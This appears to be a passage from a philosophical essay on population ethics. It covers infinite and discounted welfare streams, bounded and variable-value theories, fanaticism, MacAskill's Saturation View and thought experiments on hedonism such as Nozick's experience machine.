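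One of these experiments concerned a population that grows forever. If everyone in it counts equally, there is no best path without discounting. Koopmans found that people can always increase utility by further delaying the benefits of a sacrifice until there are more people to share them. If the population grows by 3 percent a year, the discount rate has to be at least 3 percent for a best path to exist.

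Ramsey's method still works for a growing population if each generation's average welfare counts once, whatever its size. Koopmans replaced Bliss with the "golden rule" path, which keeps consumption per person at the highest level that can last forever. A total utilitarian couldn't accept this solution, because it gives a generation of twenty billion people no more weight than one of ten billion.

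Koopmans took the result to suggest that an open-ended future "imposes mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought". A speaker in the *Study week* discussion replied that if time had no beginning either, positive discount rates would fail too. The weights they assign grow without limit further into the past, so only a rate of zero would work in an unchanging economy. It seems odd for ethics that the possible discount rates would then depend on whether time had a beginning.

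Ignoring everything after the first century doesn't help, because the best plan would then be to run down capital and consume far more in the last few years. A planner could insist on leaving some capital behind, but deciding how much would require a view about the years after the cut-off.

### Comparing infinite totals

Infinite time can also make it hard to say which of two histories is better. Suppose one history contains 1 unit of welfare in every period and another contains 2. The second is better in every period, but both totals are infinite, so the totals give no reason to prefer it.

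Infinite space causes the same problem. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, imagines a universe with infinitely many planets, where 99 percent of the people on each planet are happy and 1 percent are miserable, and a second universe with the opposite proportions. One can still pair every happy person in the first universe with a happy person in the second, and every miserable person with a miserable one, leaving nobody out. By this count, the two universes are equally good.

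If the universe already contains infinite happiness and infinite misery, nothing a person does will change either total. Someone who judges actions only by those totals then has no reason to save a drowning child, or to prefer a galaxy of hedonium to an empty one, a problem Bostrom called "infinitarian paralysis".

Some mainstream cosmological theories suggest that there are infinitely many inhabited planets. Even if we are sure that our own future is finite, its expected length can be infinite. A civilisation with a constant extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year has an expected lifetime of 1,000 years. But suppose we know only that the risk is constant and think it equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 percent. The expected lifetime is then the average of 1 divided by the risk, which is infinite because of the possible risks close to zero.

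In the 1960s, economists who studied growth found a way to rank many infinite histories without calculating totals. Under the overtaking criterion, history *x* is better than history *y* if there is a date *T* such that, for every later date *t*,

*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₜ > *y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*ₜ.

The sequence (0, 2, 2, 2, …) is better than (1, 1, 1, 1, …) because its running total moves ahead in the third period and stays ahead. In the same sense, the community that saved 95 percent of its income did better than the one that saved 90 percent.

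Some pairs of histories have no winner. The running totals of (2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …) are 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, 6, and those of (1, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …) are 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 7. The history with the higher total changes every period, so neither permanently overtakes the other.

The criterion also depends on the order of events. A history with a good period every two years overtakes one with a good period every three years. Yet both contain infinitely many good and blank periods, so rearranging the first would produce the second. This dependence is a bigger problem when comparing planets scattered through space, which lack the natural order that dates have.

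### What equal treatment rules out

Pareto and Anonymity, the principles used to argue for the world of identical poets, have versions for infinite histories. Strong Pareto applies the Pareto principle to generations instead of individuals. Finite anonymity is weaker than Anonymity because it requires only that a history stay equally good when a finite number of generations trade places. The overtaking criterion satisfies both, but it leaves some histories unranked and doesn't give any history a score.

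Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, examined which assumptions about an infinite future lead to impatience. He included a result, credited to the economist Menahem Yaari, that a function giving every history a numerical score can't treat all generations equally if it satisfies strong Pareto and small changes in a history make only small changes in its score. The economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra later showed that this holds even without the condition about small changes, so no function that scores histories with real numbers satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity (*Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics*).

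The two principles require more separate gaps between scores than the number line has room for. Suppose we list all the fractions between 0 and 1 and assign one to each period. For any number *r* between 0 and 1, let history *A*(*r*) be good in the periods whose fraction is below *r* and blank in all others. Let *B*(*r*) be the same history with one blank period made good. By strong Pareto, *B*(*r*) must score higher than *A*(*r*), which leaves a gap between the two scores. Now take a larger number *s*. *A*(*s*) has infinitely many good periods that *A*(*r*) lacks, so after at most one swap of periods, which doesn't change its score, it must also score higher than *B*(*r*). The gaps for different values of *r* therefore never overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as values of *r*, which is impossible because there are more real numbers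 between 0 and 1 than fractions.

Asking only for a complete ranking, instead of numerical scores, helps little. William Zame and Luc Lauwers showed, as Ord explains, that any ranking that satisfies the two principles either leaves some pairs of histories unranked or relies on the axiom of choice, which mathematicians use to prove that things exist without constructing them. A complete ranking that treats generations equally may therefore exist, but nobody could write down a rule for applying it.

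These results are as much a difficulty for a theory that counts knowledge or friendship as they are for hedonism, as long as the theory gives weight to infinitely many generations.

### The repairs and what they cost

Discounting makes the totals finite as long as welfare doesn't grow too quickly, but it is open to Parfit's objection about the broken glass in the forest. A more appealing version gives later welfare less weight only because later people may never exist. *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2020) defends an approach of this kind. The yearly risk of extinction acts as the discount rate, and nobody's welfare matters less in itself. This works less well if humanity may become very safe, because the expected total can be infinite when the risk might be close to zero.

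Making value bounded also removes many of the infinities, but it changes how we rank finite worlds. Ord thinks it rash to change our values to solve a technical problem. He replaces the single infinity of ordinary sums with the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of many sizes. In his method, the running totals of a history define its value. The history (1, 1, 1, …) has running totals 1, 2, 3, …, and Ord calls the corresponding infinite number *ω*. The history (2, 2, 2, …) is worth 2*ω*, and (0, 1, 1, …) is worth *ω* − 1. Doubling everyone's welfare therefore doubles the value of the history, and losing one unit of welfare lowers it by one.

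The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1979 that a civilisation could have infinitely many years of experience with finite energy by hibernating for longer and longer periods between its active ones. People usually treat such a future as equal in value to one without hibernation. By Ord's calculation, the future with hibernation may be worth only about log(*ω*), which is infinite but vastly smaller than *ω*.

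However, the method requires an arbitrary choice. To decide when two sequences represent the same number, mathematicians use an ultrafilter, a rule that classifies some sets of positions as large. There are many ultrafilters, and nobody can fully specify one of the kind needed here. For example, a history of growing joys and miseries, 1, −2, 3, −4, and so on, has running totals of 1, −1, 2, −2, and so on. This history is worth *ω*/2 + 1/2 if the odd positions count as large and −*ω*/2 if the even positions do, so the choice of ultrafilter determines whether it is infinitely good or infinitely bad. Ord prefers to accept only the comparisons that hold under every ultrafilter, but this ranks histories exactly as the overtaking criterion does.

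Timing still matters. Adding a blank period at the start of the history (1, 2, 3, …) lowers its value by *ω*, although nobody's welfare has changed. Ord points out that strong Pareto makes this unavoidable, because the new history, (0, 1, 2, …), has one unit less in every period. In infinite space, the method needs a central point from which to start adding, and our universe doesn't seem to have one.

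The method doesn't help the owner of the wine either. Ord says that it isn't meant to solve paradoxes that involve infinitely many options. Each year's glass has a finite value and is easy to compare with the next, so a better theory of infinite numbers wouldn't produce a best year.

### A missing maximum and a bad limit

If a wine improves every year, waiting forever to drink it is the worst plan available, because it ends with nothing. Every plan to drink it in a particular year ends with a glass of wine, and in most cases a superb one. Aiming for the most pleasure therefore doesn't justify keeping the bottle closed forever, but it gives no guidance about when to stop waiting, so an owner who understands the puzzle has to pick a year while knowing that a later one would have been better.

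The same problem arises when a cake must be shared among endless generations, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to the mathematician David Gale. The cake never spoils, and extra cake benefits people less the more they already have. Any unequal division could be improved by moving some cake from a generation with more to one with less, which would raise total welfare. The only equal division gives everybody nothing, which is the worst outcome. So there is no best division, although many divisions would give some cake to a great many generations.

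Koopmans described a case that does have a best path, and it ends in extinction. A population lives on a resource that it can neither replace nor fully recycle, and people need a minimum amount to survive. Without discounting, the best plan gives everyone the same share, at the level that produces the most utility per unit of the resource, which is well above the minimum. Everyone dies when the resource runs out. The population could last longer by living closer to the minimum, but total utility would be lower. Discounting would give earlier people more and bring extinction sooner.

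An attractive end state doesn't guarantee a best path to it either. Fabbri, Faggian and Freni (2016), in *Non-Existence of Optimal Programs in Continuous Time*, constructed a growth model without discounting that has exactly one golden rule state. From starting points all around that state, no path is best under the overtaking criterion.

If there is no maximum, then nobody can fully carry out the instruction to "produce as much as possible", but that doesn't make the available futures bad. A hedonist who learned that there is no largest amount of bliss could still choose to fill a billion galaxies with it. Anyone who thinks that such a future would be empty, or that its endless lives would become tedious, is objecting to the lives themselves, and the objection would apply equally if those galaxies held the most bliss possible.

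## Values that level off

If the EverBetter Wine became perfect in its twentieth year and stayed that way, its owner could drink it in any year from then on and do as well as possible. Several philosophers have proposed values that level off in a similar way, so that people could get all or nearly all of the available value without filling the universe.

### Enough and nearly enough

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz called a principle satiable if its demands "can be perfectly met". Once people have met them, they cannot satisfy the principle any further. *Sufficient Autonomy and Satiable Reasons* (Huseby, 2017) classes utilitarianism as insatiable, because there can always be more utility. In *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable?*, Edward (2022) reports that Raz thought we could fully satisfy a principle of making people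 happy, but not one of maximising pleasure. Raz criticised utilitarians for treating the two as the same.

Raz held that all the ideals at the foundation of morality and politics are satiable, though he admitted that he could support this claim only by testing one popular candidate. Edward thinks the claim conflicts with Raz's later discussion of a lifeguard who can save three swimmers or two others, but not all five. Raz said that the lifeguard has reason to save all five, and that saving three comes closer to doing so than saving two. Edward replies that someone who accepts impossible demands like this can't rule out insatiable ones. But saving all five is a task that could be completed, and a second lifeguard might make that possible, whereas producing as much pleasure as possible has no end, however many people help.

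Some familiar values seem satiable only in part. Huseby notes that a person can be perfectly free from coercion but can always have more options. He also imagines a perfectly nourished person who would benefit from extra vitamin D by getting a nice tan, but wouldn't be any better nourished. Similarly, a civilisation that had fully met one value could still have reasons to use its remaining resources for something else.

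A bounded value approaches a ceiling without ever reaching it. Suppose that *x* units of pleasure are worth

*v*(*x*) = *x* / (*x* + 1).

One unit is then worth 0.5, nine units 0.9 and 99 units 0.99. A hedonist who accepts this formula still ranks a universe of hedonium first, since it contains the most pleasure. But a civilisation with 99 units has 99 percent of the value that any future could have, so this hedonist has little reason to regret that the universe isn't filled with hedonium.

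### When extra people count for less

Hurka's *Value and population size* (1983) applies a similar idea to numbers of people. He observes that many of us think adding people has more value when there are few than when there are many, even apart from the effects on those who already exist. Sider's *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?* (1991) explains Hurka's analogy with endangered species. People go to great lengths to save the last few members of a species simply because so few are left.

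Theories of this kind are known as variable-value views, an idea that *Revisiting variable-value population principles* credits to Hurka. In a simple version, the value of a population of *n* people with average welfare *a* is

*V* = *a* × *Kn* / (*n* + *K*).

In a small population this is close to total welfare, and in a very large one it is close to *K* times average welfare. If *K* is ten billion, a population of ten billion people at welfare 100 has a value of 500 billion. Any number of people at welfare 0.1 would have a value of no more than one billion, so the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't follow.

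In *What Should We Do About Future Generations?*, Ng (1989) set out a theory that maximises "number-dampened total utility", but didn't adopt it for impartial comparisons. Ng found the Repugnant Conclusion compelling and kept the total view.

The philosopher James Hudson objected to Hurka's view with the example of a hermit who never meets anyone. The hermit's life is worth living, but on Hurka's view it could make the world worse by lowering average well-being. Whether it does could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, which seems absurd.

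Sider showed that a theory can give extra people less and less value without this result. He ranked everyone with a good life from the happiest down, and divided each person's welfare by a number that grows along the ranking. If that number grows by 1 percent per person and everyone is at welfare 10, the second person adds 9.9, the hundredth 3.7 and the thousandth less than 0.001. Every extra happy person raises the total, but it never passes 1,010. Sider didn't endorse this theory, partly because it has extreme results for distributive justice, such as counting a benefit to the happiest person in full but the same benefit to the thousandth for almost nothing.

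The number of people who have already lived creates another problem. In the simple formula, an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above roughly *a* × *n* / (*n* + *K*). About 100 billion people have lived so far. If *K* is ten billion, adding a person with 90 percent of average welfare makes the world slightly worse. For a life at a tenth of the average to count as an improvement, *K* must be at least 900 billion. But then the next ten billion people reduce the slope of the curve by only about 2 percent, so the view is nearly additive for any choice we are likely to face. Spears and Stefánsson (2024) similarly conclude, in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, that two leading variable-value views become nearly identical to the total view, given plausible figures for past populations and a very weak requirement that adding good lives can be an improvement.

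### Tiny chances of enormous goods

Ceilings also affect how we should judge gambles. Fanaticism is the view that, however good a guaranteed outcome is, a tiny chance of a sufficiently better one is preferable. The total view implies fanaticism when combined with the usual rule of multiplying each outcome's value by its probability.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* compares two options. The first is a gamble with a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. The second guarantees the common-sense utopia described earlier, with its hundred billion happy and free people. If value is proportional to resources, and the near-best future uses all 10²² stars within reach, the gamble is at least 10¹⁷ times better.

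Now suppose that the common-sense utopia provides one unit of welfare and that value follows *v*(*x*) = *x* / (*x* + 1). A guarantee of that utopia is worth 0.5. Since no prize can be worth more than 1, a 0.001 percent chance of any prize is worth at most 0.00001. In general, a guaranteed good *B* is better than any gamble that offers a prize with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, if *p* is less than *v*(*B*) divided by the ceiling on *v*.

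Diminishing returns without a ceiling don't stop a small chance of an enormous gain from outweighing a guaranteed one. If value is the base-10 logarithm of welfare, a guaranteed 1,000 units of welfare has a value of 3. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10³⁰⁰⁰ units has the same expected value, and the same chance of a larger amount has more.

Some philosophers, including Hayden Wilkinson, have defended fanaticism. Fanaticism looks bad, but so do the alternatives, and this is the paradox in Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas's 2024 paper, *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. One argument for fanaticism begins with someone who is certain to get a very good outcome and can exchange it for a 99.9 percent chance of ten times as much welfare. That seems a good trade, and so does each further trade that multiplies the welfare by ten and the chance of getting it by 0.999. After 50,000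 trades, the chance is about 2 in 10²².

Anyone who wants to avoid this result must refuse one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements is an improvement overall. With the bounded formula and a starting point of one unit, the first three trades raise the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.996. The fourth would lower it, even if its prize were infinite. So a person with bounded values will refuse unlimited gains to avoid an extra risk of less than one in a thousand. Ignoring very small probabilities would also stop the trades at some point, but the cut-off would be arbitrary. Forethought notes that this approach also violates the standard axioms of expected utility.

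Bounded values also make our choices depend on how much welfare exists in distant places. Suppose we can choose between one certain unit of welfare and a 20 percent chance of ten units. If the rest of the universe is empty, the certain unit is worth 0.5 and the gamble about 0.18. If other galaxies already contain 100 units, the gamble is better, because the curve is nearly straight there and ten units are worth almost ten times as much as one. It is strange that someone would need to know about alien welfare to choose between these options. Total utilitarians never need this information, which is probably the best reason to put up with fanaticism.

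### The Saturation View

MacAskill's Saturation View puts a ceiling on the value of each kind of experience instead of on welfare as a whole. In Forethought's draft, the possible types of experience are like points on a colour wheel, with similar types close together and a light above each point. An experience's type includes features such as joy or awe, sight or sound, and complexity, but not its level of welfare. Each good experience sends current ("intensity") to the light above its own point and, to some extent, to nearby lights. As intensity grows, the light's brightness ("illumination") rises more and more slowly towards a ceiling. The value of a world is the total illumination from good experiences minus a similar total for bad ones.

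A simplified version has nine cells in a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells are types with substantial welfare, and the central cell is for lives or experiences close to neutral. An outer type divides its intensity equally among its own cell and all adjacent cells, including diagonal ones. This makes four cells for a corner type and six for a type in the middle of a side. The illumination of a cell with intensity *x* is

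φ(*x*) = *x* / (*x* + 1).

Suppose that a corner type has 8 units of welfare, the type beside it has 6, and another corner type has 4 units of suffering. The first corner type adds an intensity of 2 to each of four cells. Its neighbour adds 1 to each of six cells, including those four. So four cells have an intensity of 3 and two have an intensity of 1, which makes the positive illumination 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. The suffering has an intensity of 1 in each of four cells and subtracts 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the world's value is 4 − 2 = 2.

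A monoculture can illuminate at most six cells, so its value stays below 6, while a varied world can illuminate all nine, so its value can approach 9. Here are the values when all the welfare belongs to one type in the middle of a side and when the eight outer types share it equally.

| Total welfare | One type | Eight types |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 3.75 | 4.58 |
| 100 | 5.66 | 8.18 |
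| 1,000 | 5.96 | 8.91 |

Variety hardly matters when there is little welfare, but 20 units of welfare divided among eight types are worth 6.04, which is more than any amount of a single type could be worth.

MacAskill thinks a realistic version would need at least trillions of trillions of cells, and that copies should lose value only once there are a great many of them. A second identical life would then be worth almost as much as the first. His view differs from the idea that identical minds are one mind. If they are, an exact copy adds no value, but a copy that sees a slightly different colour in the background counts in full, so the best future could still consist of countless near-duplicates.

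His arguments for valuing variety start from familiar cases. Michelangelo's *David* seems to have had more value than its thousandth replica, and the first journey to the South Pole was a greater achievement than the thousandth. He also thinks most people would prefer a long life of many wonderful experiences to one perfect moment repeated, even if they could never get bored.

The view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by assuming that barely good experiences can light up only a small part of the landscape. In the nine-cell version they light up only the central cell, so their total value can never exceed 1, however many there are. This assumption helps less with "rollercoaster" lives, in which great joys barely outweigh great miseries. If the theory counts experiences, the joys in these lives can light up the whole landscape, and enough such lives could be better than a smaller number of wonderful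 ones. MacAskill doesn't find that repugnant. If the theory counts whole lives instead, it favours helping people with unusual lives over worse-off people with common lives, which he finds less acceptable.

### What the critics object to

Thornley's complaint that nobody benefits from the added variety is the most direct challenge. MacAskill replies in a follow-up post on his Substack that the same complaint would apply within a single life. A person who chooses many different wonderful experiences makes some moments less good than they could have been, but the complaint fails there because the life as a whole is better. If the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance, he argues, we can think of the universe as one life.

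MacAskill's analogy between a varied life and a varied universe is weaker than he needs. Variety in a life makes that life better for the person living it, but a varied universe of strangers has no such person unless we accept that they all form one. MacAskill presents this idea partly as a poetic way of making his point, and a critic who rejects it can consistently want variety for each person but not for the universe.

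Other critics object that, on this view, patterns matter more than the beings in them. Suppose one type in the nine-cell world already has a million units of welfare. Any number of extra blissful lives of that type will add less than 0.00004 to the world's value. A single mild pleasure of 0.01 units adds about 0.005 if it belongs to the type on the opposite side of the grid. The theory therefore implies that adding this one pleasure is better than adding billions of blissful lives of the first type.

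MacAskill can reply that real cases of this kind would require astronomical numbers of near-copies, and that our intuitions may be unreliable there. But one of his main reasons for rejecting the total view is the Repugnant Conclusion, which also involves astronomical numbers, so he can't consistently dismiss intuitions about huge populations in this case.

One reader worried that the view would favour giving extra resources to a tycoon over sharing them among a billion people with similar, moderately good lives. MacAskill accepts that an unequal world can be better if it is more varied. But since welfare isn't part of a type, making someone richer or happier doesn't add variety unless it also changes the character of their life. Inequality never makes the world better if variety stays the same.

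He regards suffering as the strongest objection. If bad experiences saturate too, more torture makes a world already full of similar torture only slightly worse. A second million units of one type of suffering are as bad for the victims as the first million, but in the nine-cell version they subtract only about 0.00002. Adding one mild pleasure to an otherwise joyless world would more than make up for that.

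One alternative in Forethought's draft is to add up suffering without a ceiling. This brings back fanaticism, because a tiny chance of enough suffering would outweigh any amount of bliss. A guaranteed billion galaxies of suffering could be better than a gamble that would almost certainly produce a billion billion galaxies of bliss, but would otherwise produce a vast number of lives not quite worth living. MacAskill argues that every theory must accept fanaticism, give up maximising expected value or give suffering very little weight in some cases.

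He has also considered whether a variety of tortures is worse than the same amount of one torture. He leans weakly towards thinking so, but says that the theory could treat all suffering as one type, which would remove the preference for uniform torture. If the badness of suffering still had a ceiling, however, additional suffering would count for even less, because every kind of suffering would reduce the weight of every other kind.

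If the universe is infinite and varied enough, every type of experience may already occur infinitely often. The landscape would then be fully lit, and nothing we did could improve the world. MacAskill acknowledges that this may well be the case. He prefers to measure intensity with hyperreal numbers, which Ord used for infinite totals, so that an extra good experience adds an infinitesimal amount of value. But any real chance that part of the landscape is still dark, however small, would outweigh every infinitesimal gain. In practice, someone who followed this version would have to act as if the universe weren't saturated.

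All these results depend on how the theory measures similarity, where it puts the ceilings and how far each experience's light reaches. MacAskill allows that these choices may only be devices for producing a plausible ranking, and Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that he has fitted the theory to his own intuitions. The Saturation View shows that a precise theory can rank a monoculture well below a varied world, but it gives someone who doesn't already care about variety little independent reason to believe that ranking.

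### Why the best future may still be a narrow target

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* calls a view "easygoing" if a wide range of futures would achieve most of the value of the best feasible one, and "fussy" if few would. It argues that only a small group of views are easygoing, though we might expect a view to be easygoing if it holds that value levels off.

The essay first offers a model in which the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With five factors, the average value of a future is

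(1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.03.

A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. Only about 1.5 percent of futures score at least half as high as the one at the 99.9th percentile. A single failure can ruin an otherwise excellent future. If four factors are at 0.9 and the fifth is at 0.05, their average is 0.73 but their product is 0.03. Forethought compares this to a person whose life is going well in every respect except for chronic pain or severe depression.

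On this model, a future with maximal happiness but almost no freedom or diversity is nearly worthless, because the model multiplies the factors. A hedonist would refuse to multiply them, and a pluralist doesn't have to. If we average the five factors instead, the typical future scores 0.5. The model is best read as showing what follows if each good is worth little without the others.

The essay's other argument covers views on which value has an upper limit, beginning with those that limit the value of the universe as a whole. The universe is probably so large that everything humanity does will change its total value only slightly. Over such a small range, value rises almost in proportion to the welfare added. With *v*(*x*) = *x* / (*x* + 1) and 1,000 units of welfare elsewhere, adding two units is worth 1.998 times as much as adding one. Filling only half of the reachable galaxies would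 therefore lose about half of the value that humanity could add, much as on the total view.

The Saturation View partly avoids this, because alien lives don't affect the value of ours if they are different enough. MacAskill still thinks it makes the best future a narrow target. A civilisation full of joyful and diverse lives, all recognisably human in origin, might lack most of the possible kinds of valuable life.

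Another option is to cap the value of the difference humanity makes, whatever exists elsewhere. Forethought objects that this violates stochastic dominance, roughly the principle that one option is at least as good as another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of goodness. Suppose the rest of the universe contains 0, 10 or 20 units of welfare, with equal probability. Our action would add 10 units in the first two cases and subtract 20 in the third. The universe would still end up with 0, 10 or 20 units, with equal probability. Yet if gains follow *v*(*x*) and losses mirror it, the action has an expected value of about 0.29, while doing nothing has a value of 0.

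People who accept that value levels off must still decide how to combine good and bad things. They could apply the curve to each separately and then subtract. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star is worth 0.5, half the upper limit. If a civilisation settles all 10²² reachable stars and uses nearly everything well, its good things are worth almost 1. But if it devotes one part in 10²² of its resources, or one star's worth, to bad things, they subtract 0.5 and leave it with less than half of the achievable value. If bad things weigh more than good ones, an even smaller fraction would cause the same loss.

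This extreme sensitivity disappears if we subtract the bad from the good before applying the curve. Ten units of good and one of bad then leave nine, worth 0.9, which is more than the 0.83 that five units of good alone are worth. With separate curves for good and bad, the first option would be worth only 0.41. So the easygoing views are those on which the bad is subtracted first, the value of humanity's contribution is limited, and the limit is low enough for us to approach it.

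These views also have odd results. A future with a million galaxies of misery and just enough happiness elsewhere to cancel it out would be equal in value to extinction, but adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it a mostly great future. And if there is no limit to how bad a future can be, the risk of bad futures can easily outweigh the chance of good ones. In one of Forethought's illustrations, the best feasible future scores 1 and the worst −10,000. A one-in-10,000 chance of the worst would then make extinction preferable, even if the best were otherwise certain.

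Someone who is unsure whether value has a ceiling could average the scores that different theories give. Forethought considers giving equal weight to three views: an unbounded one, on which a common-sense utopia scores 0.0001, and two bounded ones, on which it scores 0.8. The average is about 0.53, so a guaranteed common-sense utopia would be roughly as good as a 53 percent chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. But this method gives the best feasible future a score of 1 on every theory. When astronomers discovered in the 1920s that the universe was vastly larger than they had thought, anyone using this method would have had to cut the unbounded view's weight in choices about benefits of a fixed size to less than a billionth of what it had been. Forethought finds that absurd, and thinks that more plausible methods give the unbounded view more influence over choices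 between good futures.

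## Thought experiments about pure happiness and endless life

Apart from any limit on how much a universe of bliss could be worth, many people object to the bliss itself. They often imagine a life that keeps all its pleasure but loses something else. If that life seems worse, they conclude that pleasure can't be the only thing that matters in it. The argument works only if the pleasure really stays the same, which is harder to ensure than it seems.

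### The life of a mollusc

Plato's *Philebus* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1925) contains an early thought experiment of this kind. Socrates and Protarchus are trying to decide whether pleasure or wisdom is the good. They agree that the good must be sufficient, so that anyone who has it needs nothing more. Socrates asks Protarchus whether he would like to spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures. Protarchus says he would, and that if he had enjoyment he would have everything.

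Socrates then takes away mind, memory, knowledge and true opinion. Without them, Protarchus would not know whether he was enjoying himself, would forget each pleasure as it passed and could not look forward to the next. Socrates says this would be the life of "a mollusc or some other shell-fish like the oyster". Protarchus has no reply. He doesn't want a life of perfect knowledge without any pleasure either, and he thinks everyone would prefer a mixture of the two. Socrates concludes that neither pleasure nor wisdom is the good, because neither is enough on its own.

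If the mollusc has the greatest pleasures, the example directly challenges hedonism. But O'Reilly argues in *The Jellyfish's Pleasures* that Plato's Socrates is showing that a life without thought couldn't contain the greatest pleasures. The Greek word translated as "mollusc" probably refers to a jellyfish, which Aristotle thought barely different from a plant. In the *Timaeus*, Plato explains that a disturbance in one part of the body becomes a pleasure only when it reaches the mind, and he regards sea creatures as mindless. A jellyfish might therefore undergo the bodily changes that cause pleasure in people without feeling pleased.

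A hedonist can accept that pleasure requires thought, since all the value could still lie in the pleasure. But the requirement would matter to anyone building hedonium. Bostrom's imaginary AI saved resources by leaving out memory, language and executive function. If pleasure depends on being able to notice and reflect on it, leaving these out might leave nothing worth having. Whether pleasure does depend on this is partly a question about how minds work. O'Reilly contrasts Plato with the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who suggests that many animals feel things like thirst and pain without being fully conscious.

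### The experience machine

To test hedonism itself, we need a subject whose mind is intact. Nozick described one in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the book that also contains the utility monster. A person floats in a tank while a machine stimulates their brain to produce any experiences they like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years they come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years' experiences. While in the tank, they believe it is all really happening. Other people can plug in too, so the person doesn't have to stay out to look after them.

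Nozick thought that we wouldn't plug into the experience machine, and he gave three reasons. People who want to write a novel want to have really written it, not just to feel as if they had. We want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone who has floated in a tank for years is an "indeterminate blob". And the machine would confine us to a world that human beings had made up. To meet these objections, Nozick imagined a second machine that would turn people into whatever sort of person they wished to be, and a third that would produce any result they wanted to cause in the world. He thought we would still refuse, because we want to live our lives ourselves.

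The case compares two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside, only one of which is in contact with reality. If one is better, something besides experience must matter. The case is therefore an argument against any theory on which only experiences are good for people, including hedonism.

Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, defends a theory of that larger kind. On his view, many different experiences are good for us, and pleasure is only one ingredient of them. He imagines a three-year-old who chooses to spend two years in the tank eating chocolate cake, comes out at five, and chooses the same again. Her life has plainly gone wrong, but a child who spent all day eating real cake, and never felt sick, would have missed just as much. Kraut concludes that the problem is the narrowness of her experience, not the illusion. He also imagines a music lover who uses the machine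 to hear Bach's sonatas for solo violin. This person is mistaken about where the sound comes from, but Kraut thinks the music is worth no less to them. He adds that people who read novels spend many hours with characters who don't exist, and that only a philistine would call that time wasted.

The music example is convincing because we mostly want music for its sound. Friendship is a harder case, because someone who seems to make a friend in the tank has no friend, and many people wouldn't want that even if they would never find out. Kraut says he has left aside the related problem of false friends who betray us behind our backs, so his lecture doesn't answer the part of Nozick's case that seems hardest to rebut.

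Despite their disagreement, Nozick and Kraut would both object to hedonium, Nozick because it has no contact with reality and Kraut because it resembles the child with her cake.

### The discovery pill

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a narrower test in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007). The futurist Greg Stock had told him that pills would one day replace the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he wouldn't take them. When Stock answered that they would be much more fun than actual scientific work, Yudkowsky said that in that case he would make sure never to take them. Each was surprised by the other's attitude.

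The pill supplies the joy of discovery, or more of it, without the discovery. A hedonist might point out that discoveries make scientists happy. Yudkowsky replies that an action can have several consequences that a person values. If he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post, he wants the pain to stop for its own sake and also wants to finish the post. To show that all value reduces to happiness, a hedonist would have to show that nothing else counts in any decision, not just that happiness is among the reasons for every one.

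He also considers a holodeck, a simulated world in which someone might fall in love with a character that has no mind. He wouldn't enter it even if he could take another pill to forget that it was a simulation. This addresses the suspicion that people only dislike knowing they have been fooled.

One reader objected that if a person can give no further reason for valuing something, then valuing it must make them happy. But the reader called this a "conceptual convention". If "happiness" just means whatever a person ultimately cares about, everyone pursues happiness by definition, and a maximiser couldn't use that definition to design a happiness pill.

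The exchange with Stock also shows that one person's reaction can prove little about what is good. Yudkowsky's refusal is good evidence of what he values, but Stock apparently felt no inclination to refuse, and we can't tell from the case which of them is right.

### Organic unities

Yudkowsky doesn't think discovery has value without anyone to enjoy it. He says a screensaver producing beautiful pictures that nobody ever saw would be worth nothing to him. The philosopher G. E. Moore had made a similar point about beauty in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore thought that a beautiful object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it, and that awareness alone has little value either, but that enjoying beautiful things is among the best things we know. He called this combination an organic unity, meaning a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values its parts would have on their own.

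Moore saw that pleasure could be necessary for value without being responsible for all of it. Suppose that a discovery nobody enjoys is worth 0, the joy without any discovery is worth 2, and the joy of a real discovery is worth 10. Removing the joy takes the value from 10 to 0, but a hedonist can't infer that the joy was responsible for all 10 units, because the joy by itself is worth only 2 and the other 8 belong to the combination. Hedonism therefore doesn't follow from the observation that every good life contains pleasure and that nothing is good without it.

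Adding something good can also make a whole worse. Moore thought that cruelty is worse when the cruel person enjoys it, although pleasure is usually good. Kraut describes wholes that are good despite having bad parts. Fear, frustration and sadness can deepen a life when they are part of a struggle the person comes through.

In *Well-Being and Time*, the philosopher David Velleman compares two lives that contain equally good moments in a different order, so that one steadily improves and the other deteriorates. He thinks most people would regard the improving life as better, though he doesn't insist on this judgement. If the order matters, we can't work out how good a life is by adding up the value of its moments.

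Moore's principle of organic unities casts doubt on the formula *V* = *N* × *i* × *t*, which makes a thousand years of bliss a thousand times as good as one. But the principle doesn't automatically favour variety. It also allows someone to claim that an unbroken aeon of bliss is worth more as a whole than the sum of its years. Rejecting the formula removes an argument for repetition but doesn't show that repetition is bad, so we still have to judge the particular whole.

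### Two oysters

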